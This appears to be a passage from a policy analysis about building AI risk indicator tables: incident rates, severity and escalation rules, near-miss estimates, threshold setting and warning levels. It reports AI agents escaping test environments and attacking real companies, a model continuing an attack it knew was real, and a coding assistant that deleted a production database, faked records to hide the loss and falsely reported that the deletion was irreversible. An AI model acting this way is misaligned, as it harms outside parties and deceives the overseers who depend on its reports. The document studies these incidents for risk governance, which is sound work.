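The denominator of an incident rate should be the number of opportunities for the incident to happen. For escapes from tests, that means the number of test runs in which the model could have reached something outside the test. For attacks by customers, it might be the number of active accounts, and for agents that work unattended, it might be hours of operation.

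The 2026 cases show how much this choice can affect the reported rate. Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, which is nearly 2,000 times as high. AISI gave its agents open internet access and counted failed attempts, while Anthropic included any run in which Claude could have got online and counted only successful break-ins. Anthropic's models were responsible for most of AISI's cases, so the gap can't mean that one developer's models are 2,000 times safer.

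The numerator also needs a careful definition, because the AISI case can be counted as 19 actions, 10 runs or one database entry. Any of these units can work if the table's owner uses the same one throughout.

Changes in how people use AI can also distort a rate. If the typical run grows from one hour to ten and incidents per run rise fivefold, incidents per hour fall by half. Hours are the better unit in this case because a longer run gives an agent more chances to go wrong.

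A table should show the total number of incidents as well as the rate. The rate is evidence about how well the safeguards work, but a risk tolerance limits the harm per year, however much people use AI. If agents do ten times as much work with half as many incidents per hour of work, the safeguards have improved, but the public still faces five times as many incidents.

### Severity scales and escalation rules

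An incident count isn't much use if it gives a rude chatbot the same weight as a break-in. A severity scale ranks incidents by the harm done, and an escalation rule determines which ones someone more senior must handle. Gomez and colleagues designed a rule for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. It sorts incidents into three groups: escalate, alert (share information or offer support) and discard.

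An assessor first checks that AI helped to cause the event and that the event is in scope. Some events then go straight to the top level even if no one has been harmed: a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer losing control of a model. The designers based this rule on the World Health Organization's requirement that countries report any case of smallpox, SARS or a new human influenza. Waiting for deaths to accumulate would use up the time available to contain an outbreak.

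For other events, the assessor looks for earlier incidents with the same root cause and grades any they find together with the new one. The precedent is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers computer failures at financial firms. Its thresholds include more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption and more than €100,000 in losses. Firms must add up related failures, so four failures costing €30,000 each count as a €120,000 loss, which exceeds the loss threshold.

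The assessor then grades the harm on a five-level scale. Harm at level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) leads to escalation if it is also spreading across borders. The remaining checks cover irreversible damage that affects other countries, and near misses that reveal a weakness other systems may share. Such near misses lead to an alert.

Gomez and colleagues tried the rule on ten cases. It escalated five, gave alerts for two and discarded three. It worked well for sudden, serious events such as a state-backed espionage campaign that used Claude. Adding up related events changed the outcome for sexualised deepfakes made with xAI's Grok, which users produced at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. Each image might rate only 2 or 3, but the researchers rated them together at 4 or 5.

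That result depends partly on judgement. The researchers report that the deepfakes did not reach Level 4 in any single category under the scale's numerical definitions. Those definitions suit deaths and financial losses better than humiliation. Ten cases picked by the scale's designers are also an easy test.

OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The rule discards this case because AI did not cause the attack. It would still be a serious safeguard failure, so the developer should record it in its own table even if no international body needs to respond.

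Some harms have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A rule that responded to any such harm would always be triggered. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks' fraud monitoring, which raises an alarm when losses rise well above their usual level. This requires a reliable baseline and a shared definition of the harm, which AI developers don't yet have.

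The Hugging Face break-in came after this work, but it would probably have been escalated immediately because of OpenAI's loss of control. The AISI case looks more like an alert. An assessor could also group the two cases, because both arose from hacking tests with reduced safeguards, and ask whether every developer's test environments needed attention. California's threshold did not prompt any of these responses.

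### What an empty record can prove

No AI catastrophe has happened yet, and it is natural to take some comfort from that. Suppose that every year carries the same chance p of a catastrophe. The chance of n years in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is simple when n is large:

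95% upper bound on p ≈ 3 / n

To show from history alone that the yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000, the world would need about 30,000 years without a catastrophe. ChatGPT came out four years ago, and an exact calculation from four years without a catastrophe can only put an upper bound of 53% on the yearly risk.

Counting each developer separately doesn't lower the bound on their combined risk. Five developers over four years make 20 developer-years, which lowers the annual bound to about 14% per developer, but the chance that at least one of the five causes a catastrophe in a given year could still be as high as 53%. The calculation also assumes constant risk, although a safe year with 2022 models is weak evidence about 2026 models.

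The 3/n rule is more useful for events with many trials. AISI knew of no harm in 122 runs, so as many as 2.5% of such runs could still cause harm. By the same rule, at Anthropic's rate of one break-in per 23,500 runs, a developer would have to check about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one break-in. A spot check of a few hundred runs would almost certainly find none.

### Estimating risk from near misses

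Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so they seem to offer a way around the problem:

catastrophes per year = precursors per year × chance that a precursor becomes a catastrophe

A precursor is an event that could have led to a catastrophe, such as an AI agent escaping from a test. If agents escape 20 times a year and one escape in 1,000 would end in catastrophe, the yearly risk is about 2%.

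Twenty precursors in a year are enough for a fair estimate of how often they occur. If they happen independently, the true rate is probably between 12 and 31 a year. The chance that a precursor becomes a catastrophe is much harder to estimate. If none of the 20 did, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 15% on that chance. Multiplying 20 by 15% gives an upper bound of three catastrophes a year, which is the same bound the rule gives for one year without a catastrophe, using no near-miss data. With 200 precursors, the bound on the chance would fall to 1.5%, but the bound on catastrophes would still be three a year.

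Counting near misses therefore improves the estimate only if there is independent evidence about how likely they are to escalate. One way to get this evidence is to estimate how often each remaining barrier would fail to stop an escaped agent. Suppose that monitoring fails to stop the agent in time in 20% of cases, the target's defences fail in 10%, and 5% of successful break-ins become catastrophic. If these failures are independent, an escape has a 0.1% chance of becoming catastrophic. A developer can test its monitoring with drills and ask security firms about defences, but the 5% figure would be mostly judgement.

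The weakest assumption is that the barriers fail independently, since one mistake can defeat several of them. In Anthropic's tests, neither the company nor its partner knew that the machines were online, and neither was watching the logs closely enough to find out. The two victims that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed either. If an agent that gets past the monitoring then has a 50% chance of getting past each of the other barriers, the overall chance of a catastrophe is 5% instead of 0.1%. With 20 escapes a year, there would be one catastrophe a year on average. The chance also rises as models get better at hacking, even if the number of escapes stays the same.

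It is also debatable which catastrophe these events are precursors of. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (giving models the intended goals). It found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and most of the time Claude mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. OpenAI likewise described its models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow test. On this view, the escapes are near misses for accidental damage by agents and weak evidence about models that deliberately resist control.

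In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the company it was attacking was real and continued the attack. The newest of the three Claude models stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic warns against reading a trend into three isolated incidents, but a model that knowingly continues an attack on a real company is at least a partial precursor of one that ignores its operators.

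Near-miss rows also depend on people's willingness to report. Gomez and colleagues note that developers see most hazards first and have the least incentive to report them. Aviation rules require near misses to be investigated without blame. If a team were penalised for every near miss, its quickest way to improve the reading would be to stop recording them. Thresholds based on severity, slow discovery or a repeat of the same cause are safer, because a team isn't penalised for finding a larger number of minor cases.

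### Checking the other rows against incidents

Incident rows are most valuable as a check on the leading indicators and safeguards, because an incident can show that a reassuring reading was wrong. A year without incidents can't confirm such a reading.

Before July 2026, AISI's simulations had suggested that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could carry out long, complex cyberattacks, although simulated networks are arguably easier targets than real ones. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI accepted that these abilities "do apply in real-world settings". Anyone responsible for a table row tracking such simulation results therefore had good reason to give that leading indicator more weight.

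The break-in also raised the question of whether OpenAI's models had already reached the "critical" threshold in its safety framework. One expert told Fortune (2026) that on a plain reading they had. Another thought the threshold's reference to finding unknown software flaws "of all severity levels" left room for dispute. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions on the point. The owner of a threshold needs to rewrite it if people can't agree on whether it has been crossed even after a real attack.

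The alert of 27 June is the most instructive detail for safeguards. The monitoring tool worked and staff looked into the alert, but they then made the wrong decision. An indicator like the one in the specimen table, which measures the share of serious alerts that staff review within a day, could therefore have stayed well above its threshold. For a better control indicator, someone else would review a sample of the alerts that staff had dismissed and record how many should have stopped the test.

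## Setting the thresholds

A threshold is useful only if people can tell when an indicator has crossed it and still have time to respond. Experts disagreed about whether OpenAI's models had crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, even after the models had broken into a real company. Whoever sets a threshold also has to choose what to measure and how much evidence of danger is enough to act on.

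### Computing power, capability and risk

A compute threshold is a limit on the number of calculations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as posing "systemic risk" and gives their developers extra duties. A capability threshold is something the model can do, such as explaining clearly how to make a deadly pathogen. A risk threshold, such as a risk tolerance, is a probability of a given harm.

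*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends different uses for compute, capability and risk thresholds. A developer can forecast computing power before training starts, so a compute threshold can identify models that need closer scrutiny, but computing power is too crude a measure of danger to decide anything more. Capability is a more direct indicator of danger and testers can measure it, so capability thresholds should trigger safeguards. Risk thresholds are the best in principle because they concern the harm itself, but estimates of AI risk rest on little data, and a company that wants to release a model can bias them downwards.

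They therefore recommend setting a risk threshold first, using scenarios to work out which capability would push risk above it, and placing the capability threshold there. The risk estimate should inform this choice but not determine it. A company could keep a capability threshold that looks too loose if it has good reason to distrust the estimate, or if the capability has large benefits.

A company that is free to set the estimate aside can decide afterwards that a risk was acceptable. Preventing this is one of the paper's arguments for risk thresholds. To limit the problem, Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a risk threshold could oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, who might have a veto, or to run further tests with outsiders. An unreliable estimate would then not block a release by itself, but people other than those who want the release would also judge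 it.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would instead make computing power the main trigger, in their case for a worldwide pause. They argue that tests of dangerous abilities miss failures that nobody has thought of, whereas computing power is an objective measure and allows intervention before a dangerous model exists. They would use broad capability tests to adjust the limit, because better training methods make any fixed limit obsolete. For instance, if a new model matched the previous best with a fifth of the computing power, a regulator might cut a limit of 10²⁵ operations to 2 × 10²⁴.

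Their case is strongest for a treaty, where countries need to verify each other's compliance, and weaker for a table that guides releases. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites pretraining compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong. A limit on it, like a limit on pretraining loss, would miss whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards.

### What experts and companies have proposed since

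In autumn 2024, researchers from the OECD, Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI asked experts what they wanted from thresholds (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part, though not all of them answered every question. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A separate public consultation with open questions drew 45 participants.

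| Statement, in short | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Developers should add safeguards when a model exceeds a capability threshold | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about release | 1.22 |
| Compute thresholds alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
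| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| Risk thresholds should not be strict rules, because risk estimates are unreliable | 0.00 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Koessler and colleagues argue that risk estimates should inform decisions but are too unreliable for a strict rule. The experts broadly agreed with the first claim but were neutral on average about the second, which is more contentious. Experts in the private sector leaned slightly against using compute thresholds to select models for scrutiny (−0.17, compared with 0.79 for everyone else) and were neutral on deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds (−0.08, compared with 0.70).

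The survey is weaker evidence that thresholds are a good idea, because it had no direct question about this and, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge, its questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. Jonas Schuett also co-wrote the 2024 paper, and the survey uses that paper's categories.

Companies have mostly settled on capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls them an effective compromise because they are easier to measure than risk and a better proxy for it than computing power. The forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Four months later, the forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explained that most frameworks use two thresholds in sequence. A model crosses the first when it gains an ability that could enable extreme harm, and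 the company then assesses it more rigorously and strengthens safeguards. The company uses the second to decide whether the model, with those safeguards, is safe enough to release or train further.

The companies disagree about what to compare the risk with. Some use a fixed starting point, such as the world of 2023, while others count only the risk that a model adds to what existing tools already allow. The forum warns that the second method permits "risk creep". Suppose each new model may add up to 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophe. Ten successive models could each add 0.09 points and pass, yet together raise the risk by 0.9 points. The second model would already have failed if the risk were measured against a fixed starting point. But a fixed starting point can also make a company hold back a model when an equally dangerous one is free to download, which harms the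 company a lot without protecting anyone. A regulator's table should therefore track the total risk, even if developers use the added risk to decide on individual releases.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that capability thresholds still mainly capture whether a harm is possible. They often leave out how likely it is, which also depends on factors such as the number of attackers and the state of society's defences. This makes it hard to justify calling any particular safeguard sufficient. The calculations below can't supply the missing probabilities, but they show what someone would have to assume to defend a particular number.

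### Step one: the cost of errors

Suppose a developer has to choose between releasing a model and delaying it. Delaying a harmless model is a false alarm and costs C. Releasing a dangerous one is a missed danger and costs L, meaning the loss that a delay would have prevented. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous:

expected cost of delaying = (1 − p) × C

expected cost of releasing = p × L

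Delaying is the cheaper choice when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C. Rearranging gives the rule:

act when p > C / (C + L)

If a needless delay costs $200 million and a missed danger costs $20 billion, the developer should delay when the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 0.2 / 20.2, or about 1%. It should therefore delay even if it is 98% sure that the model is harmless.

To turn this into a threshold for a row, someone has to estimate how likely danger is at each reading. If experts put the probability at 0.3% for a model that scores 40% on a hacking test, 1% for one that scores 55% and 4% for one that scores 70%, the developer should delay any model that scores above 55%.

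Cheaper responses justify lower thresholds. Suppose another round of outside testing costs $2 million and would catch half of all dangerous models. If a model is dangerous, the testing prevents an average loss of $10 billion, so under the rule it is worth running once the probability of danger exceeds 0.02%. A single row can therefore have several thresholds, with inexpensive precautions at low readings and a halt at high ones.

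The threshold also depends on whose losses count. The developer pays the full $200 million for a delay, but it might pay only $1 billion of the $20 billion in damage. If it counts only its own losses, its threshold rises from 1% to 17%. This can happen without any dishonesty, and it is a good reason for someone other than the developer to set L.

The main objection is that for the worst harms L is unknowable, or so large that the rule fails. If L is infinite, the threshold is zero and the developer must never release anything. Ziosi and colleagues similarly consider cost–benefit analysis in general poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under great uncertainty.

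One reply is that caution can also do enormous harm. A delay might hold up a medical advance or let a less careful developer take the lead, so an argument that treats only one side of the decision as infinite is incomplete. Another reply is that the rule needs only the ratio of L to C, which people can work out from a proposed threshold. A threshold of 5% implies that a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and a threshold of 0.1% implies 999 times. People who can't put a number on the harm from a catastrophe may still be able to say that 19 is far too low.

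It also helps to try a range of values for L. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar method from climate planning, robust decision making, which tests each option against many possible futures. If L could be anywhere from $20 billion to $2 trillion, the threshold in the example ranges from 1% to 0.01%. A model with a 3% chance of being dangerous exceeds every threshold in that range, so the uncertainty about L doesn't affect the decision. For a model with a 0.1% chance, the decision depends on L, so the rule can't settle it.

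In such cases a regulator can use a risk tolerance instead, but copying one from another industry is difficult. Koessler and colleagues cite a review in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Dutch nuclear rules deliberately make the limit a hundred times stricter for each tenfold increase in deaths, allowing a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for 10 deaths and 1 in 10 million for 100. The same formula would allow 1 in 10 trillion for 100,000 deaths. No AI developer could show that it met such a limit. By comparison, experts' estimates of epidemic risk for the Forecasting Research Institute were in tenths of a percent.

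### Step two: lead time

The first step gives the danger level, but a developer that waits for that reading has no time left to prepare. If the measure grows at a steady rate, the alert threshold is:

alert threshold = danger level / 2^(response time / doubling time)

Suppose the danger level is a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. Suppose also that the horizon doubles every four months and the developer needs six months to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. In those six months, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, so the alert threshold is about 57 hours. If the horizon doubled every two months, it would grow eightfold and the alert threshold would be 20 hours.

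METR's two estimates of the actual trend also give different alert thresholds. The threshold would be about 88 hours with the original doubling time of seven months and about 49 hours with the recent one of three and a half months. Using the wrong trend matters much more than missing a crossing by a few hours.

The response time has to cover the whole period from the crossing to the finished safeguard. If the developer runs the test only every three months, a crossing could go unnoticed for that long, which lengthens the response time from six months to nine and lowers the threshold to 34 hours. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that most safety practices need over two years of preparation. With a four-month doubling time, two years of notice requires an alert at two and a half hours. The developer should start work on safeguards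 of this kind straight away rather than wait for an alert.

The formula also assumes smooth growth, but the horizon jumps with each new model. A developer might test a model with a 56-hour horizon, just below the alert threshold, and train its next model six months later. On the same trend, that model would have a 158-hour horizon, so the alert would come when the horizon was only two hours below the danger level. The developer can reduce this problem by testing models partway through training. It can also forecast the next model's horizon before training begins, and treat a forecast above the alert threshold as an alert.

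Google DeepMind has used a version of this approach since its first safety framework. Google DeepMind (2024) promised to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached a "critical capability level", its term for a dangerous ability. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* added an "alert threshold" to these tests, which flags when a model may be reaching such a level. Google DeepMind (2025), in a post updated in April 2026, added "tracked capability levels" in some areas to identify less extreme risks sooner.

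An independent commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels but finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability. Outsiders could check the lead time if the company published each alert threshold with the growth rate it assumed and the time it needed to respond.

### Step three: noise

A test score is an estimate from a limited number of tasks. If a model solves a share p of n independent tasks, then:

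95% margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A model that scores 60% on 50 tasks could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 46% to 74%, a margin of error of about 14 points either way. If the danger level is 70%, that score is not enough to conclude that the model is below it.

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks. Repeating the same 50 tasks helps less, because it averages out the luck in each attempt but not the luck in which tasks the testers chose. Similar tasks also add less information than distinct ones. If the 50 tasks are five variations on each of ten problems, the margin could be as wide as 30 points.

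Control indicators have the same problem. In the specimen table, the share of planted sabotage attempts that monitoring catches fell from 96% to 92%. If the developer planted 50 attempts each time, monitoring missed only two more than before, four instead of two. The plausible range for the true rate is then about 81% to 97%, which extends well below a minimum of 90%. It is safer to compare the threshold with the top of the plausible range for risk indicators and with the bottom for control indicators.

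Weak elicitation is a different kind of error. Testers often fail to get a model to show the best it can do, which mostly makes the model look weaker than it is, and adding tasks doesn't fix this. Ziosi and colleagues note that tests may give a model fewer attempts, less computing time or worse tools than later users will have, and that small changes in the wording of a prompt can change the result. If a model solves a task on 20% of its attempts, a tester who allows one attempt will probably see it fail, while a user who allows ten independent attempts has an 89% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

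The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to include a safety margin for tests that don't bring out a model's full capabilities, for later improvements in capability and for safeguards that users get around. Ziosi and colleagues find that company frameworks often leave out such a margin. A developer could estimate part of the margin by checking how much its earlier models' scores rose after release as people found better ways to use them. If the usual gain was ten points, the developer could lower its thresholds by ten points.

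Margins can also be too large. If the 57-hour alert threshold is lowered by a third to allow for weak elicitation and by another third for sampling error, it drops to 25 hours. With a pessimistic growth rate as well, the alert may stay on permanently, and staff will then start to ignore it. The cost-of-errors rule helps because frequent alerts are acceptable when they trigger only precautions that are easy to take.

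#### Repeat readings and standing down

If each monthly test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, and errors are independent between tests, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. If the developer acts only after two alarms in a row, the chance of acting on false alarms falls below 3%. Waiting for the second alarm adds a month of delay, which lowers the alert threshold in the earlier example from 57 to 48 hours. A sensible compromise is to begin less burdensome precautions after one alarm and more burdensome ones after a second.

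The developer also needs a rule for ending an alert. If the alert starts at 60% and stops as soon as the score falls below 60%, a model scoring near that level will trigger and cancel it repeatedly by chance. Engineers usually solve this by setting the ending level lower than the starting level, so that an alert that starts at 60% ends only after, say, two readings below 45%.

That works for control indicators because a safeguard can recover. It is riskier for capability indicators, because a finished model doesn't normally lose an ability between tests, and a lower score probably reflects chance or weaker elicitation. The developer should stand down only if it finds a fault in the original test, or if better evidence, such as a laboratory trial, shows that the ability is less dangerous than it seemed. Someone with no stake in the release should make that decision.

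### Can anyone measure it?

All of this assumes that the threshold refers to something measurable, but many published thresholds don't. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed "red lines", meaning abilities that no AI system should have or actions that none should take. Clymer and colleagues later proposed two thresholds for the automation of AI research, following a workshop with 20 participants. The table compares examples from both proposals with thresholds from the AI Act and from Meta.

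| Threshold | Can anyone measure it? |
|---|---|
| AI Act: more than 10²⁵ operations in training | Yes, from the developer's records, but it reveals little about danger |
| Meta: "PhD level proficiency in biology" | Partly. Exams exist, but testers could choose different ones, and a good score may not carry over to a laboratory |
| Red line: carrying out cyberattacks alone that cause serious financial losses | Partly. Simulated networks can test the ability, but someone has to define "serious" |
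| Red line: acting to "unduly increase" its power and influence | No, until someone defines "unduly" |
| Clymer and colleagues, Threshold One: losing AI agents would reduce a company's productivity more than laying off half its researchers and software engineers | Roughly, from surveys and trials |
| Clymer and colleagues, Threshold Two: AI agents can quickly reach catastrophic abilities with little computing power or human help | Not directly, because the obvious test is to let them try |

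No company will lay off half its staff to measure Threshold One directly, but the threshold can be approximated. If losing half the staff would halve output, the threshold is crossed when AI agents more than double output. A company could estimate the gain by withdrawing agents from randomly chosen teams for a few weeks. This could overstate the gain, because people who have come to depend on agents might do worse without them than they did before agents existed.

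Anthropic's research staff estimated the gain in March 2026 as fourfold, which would be well past Threshold One, but the company had not crossed it if the true gain was less than twofold. The threshold's definition fits poorly with the name that Clymer and colleagues give it, "AI agents automate most internal research and engineering", because agents could double a company's output while people still directed nearly all of the work.

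To meet Threshold Two, the agents would have to reach, within, say, a year, abilities that could kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. They would have to do so with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training, and with help from no more than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. Clymer and colleagues don't propose a metric for this threshold because they think predicting such rapid improvement takes varied evidence that is hard to specify in advance. They describe both thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", and without a metric the second can only be a communication tool for now. In an indicator table, it would have to be a heading over several measurable rows, such as the pace of progress in training methods and the rate of improvement on tests of dangerous abilities.

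It can be better to leave a threshold blank, as with some of the nuclear indicators. In a policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic listed some abilities that might need stronger safeguards but said the exact thresholds were "not clear at present". It promised to keep assessing those risks and to set the thresholds in a later version. A blank threshold needs a deadline, because otherwise the company can put off the decision until a model already has the ability.

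### Does precision miss the danger?

Bodkin and colleagues cite a warning about concrete red lines from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). For that study, Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them, from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere, in August and September 2025. The interviewees were divided on whether red lines for automated AI research were a good idea, but almost all favoured measures to increase transparency.

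A forecasting researcher at a non-profit warned that as a red line becomes more concrete, it becomes "more decoupled" from the danger behind it. For example, a company could cross Threshold One without having automated most of its research. Other interviewees doubted that anyone could verify compliance, and one called the prospect "a nightmare". Timing was another worry, because a red line that comes too early could block useful work and one that comes too late is useless.

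Five of the researchers interviewed clearly preferred transparency to rigid thresholds. One wanted mandatory reporting and monitoring, so that people could make informed decisions as the technology developed. Another expected that any threshold set now would look "pretty silly" in hindsight. The sample was small and not random, so the interviews are better evidence of what researchers argue than of how common each view is.

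When indicators are only reported and nobody has committed to a limit, a company can decide that each new reading is still acceptable. Koessler and colleagues wanted thresholds to fix this weakness. A former researcher at a leading AI company described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", and a fixed number is useful for the same reason, because it is hard to argue with under pressure to release.

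An indicator table can preserve more of a threshold's meaning by stating the danger in plain words beside the number. For Threshold One, the description might be "people no longer direct most of the research" and the number might be a twofold gain in output. If the number crosses its threshold first, the company begins the planned response, and the owner checks whether the description is also true. If the description becomes true while the number is still below its threshold, the company should respond anyway and then replace the number.

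## Combining the rows and keeping the table current

Most rows in an indicator table can be useful on their own, but a board or minister with twenty rows to read will also want a warning level, a single grade that summarizes them. A regulator that has set a risk tolerance needs a total risk figure to compare with it.

### Worst row, count or weighted score

The simplest rule is to set the overall warning level by the worst row. Good readings in other rows then can't hide a bad one, but each added row makes a false alarm more likely. If each of ten rows has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 40% chance of at least one. The rule also gives a developer a reason to keep the table short, since an extra row can raise the warning level but never lower it.

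Counting crossed rows reduces false alarms. With the same ten rows, the chance of three or more false alarms at once is about 1%. But a count gives an escaped model the same importance as a backlog of safety alerts, and a single disastrous reading doesn't raise the level.

A weighted score can give the escape more importance, but it also lets good rows offset bad ones. Suppose five equally weighted rows each run from 0 (safe) to 100 (emergency). A table with four rows at 10 and one at 100 averages 28, which is a better score than a table with all five rows at 30, even though the first table contains an emergency. People who dislike a result can also adjust the weights until it improves.

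None of these rules reflects how the rows relate to each other. Every step of a harm scenario must succeed for the harm to occur, so one very difficult step can keep that scenario's risk low even when the other rows look bad. But any one scenario is enough for a catastrophe. It therefore makes sense to combine the rows within each scenario first, using the estimated chance of each step, and then base the warning level on the worst scenario.

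### Updating a probability

Another method starts with a probability of danger and updates it on each row. The strength of a sign is its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of the sign if there is danger / chance of the sign if there is none

The update uses odds, which are the chance of danger divided by the chance of no danger:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio of the first sign × likelihood ratio of the second sign

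Suppose the starting probability of danger is 2%, or odds of 1 to 49, and two signs appear that are each five times as likely when the danger is present as when it is absent. If the signs are independent, the odds become 25 to 49, a probability of about 34%. If they are the same sign measured twice, the second adds no information and the odds become 5 to 49, or about 9%.

Most real cases fall in between. If the second sign is still twice as likely with danger as without it once the first is known, the probability of danger is 17%. For example, a rise in both the public capability index and METR's time horizon should count for much less than twice as much as a rise in one, because their tasks overlap heavily.

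Reassuring readings also belong in the total, because leaving them out would bias it upwards. If a sign appears in 50% of dangerous cases and 10% of safe ones, its absence lowers the probability of danger from 2% to about 1.1%.

The likelihood ratios are the weak point, because they come from judgement and the answer is very sensitive to them. With two independent signs, a ratio of 2 for each gives a probability of 7.5% and a ratio of 10 for each gives 67%, so the table should show the result as a range. The method is still useful because it makes people state how strong they think each sign is and how much the signs overlap.

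### Warning levels defined in words

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues combine their seven loss-of-control indicators through written descriptions instead of arithmetic. Their scale, which the Institute for Security and Technology published in February 2026, borrows from public warning systems such as Britain's terrorism threat levels. "Production" means ordinary use outside research and testing. The main conditions are, in short:

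| Level | Conditions |
|---|---|
| 0, white | No indications anywhere |
| 1, green | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, yellow | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, orange | Multiple production incidents with consistent patterns; two or more indicators together; signs becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4, red | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
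| 5, black | Control fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective and harm at scale |

One of Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' cases shows how hard the scale is to apply. In 2025 a coding assistant deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, then created over 4,000 fake user records to mask the loss and falsely claimed that the deletion could not be reversed. The incident happened in production, so it cannot be Level 1. The researchers link it to deception, self-preservation and scheming, so it combines three indicators with concealment and measurable harm.

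Those are three of the four conditions listed for Level 4, but the wording does not make clear whether all four are required. Semicolons separate them, and the list ends with "and/or" before a further alternative. If any one condition is enough, the world had reached Level 4 before the scale was published. If all four are required, production incidents must also be "widespread", which the scale does not define with a number.

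Public counts don't settle that either. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, 121 of them rated severe. The reports are unverified, an AI classifier labelled them, and nobody knows how many uses of agents they came from. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also count insecure code as an indication, citing a study that found security flaws in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-generated files. Such flaws are widespread, but few people would call them loss of control.

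The test-environment escapes of 2026 are also hard to assign to a level. The agents that broke into Hugging Face began in a controlled evaluation, which suggests Level 1, but they attacked a real company. The UK AI Security Institute's tests are just as hard to place, and Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that the agents in them also showed signs of deception. The Hugging Face case seems to fit Level 4's alternative condition, which covers systems that can operate outside intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms.

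Someone who counts only verified production incidents and requires every condition for a level could therefore defend Level 2, while someone who accepts any single condition would choose Level 4. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to name a current level because they consider that beyond the scope of their paper. No level on the scale has a response attached to it, so for now the scale only describes the situation.

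A few edits would remove much of the ambiguity. The definition of each level could specify whether all its conditions must be met or only one, and a rate per million hours of use could replace "widespread". An incident could count as a production incident if it affected outsiders, wherever it began. The scale also needs a time window, such as the past twelve months, so that old incidents don't keep the level high indefinitely.

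### Forecasts from people and from AI

A forecaster combines the evidence, by judgment or with a model, into a probability that a regulator can compare directly with a risk tolerance. The Forecasting Research Institute has collected such forecasts from people and AI.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as AI directly causing the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Its human panel answered in May and June 2026. The experts also gave separate answers for slow AI progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

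In September the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard on which AI models forecast similar events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that AIRO uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with at most one per model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The headline figure is the unweighted median of their forecasts. Each week, every model chooses web searches, reads the sources and submits its probabilities with a short justification, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

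| Probability of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRO, 10 September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Median expert, May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
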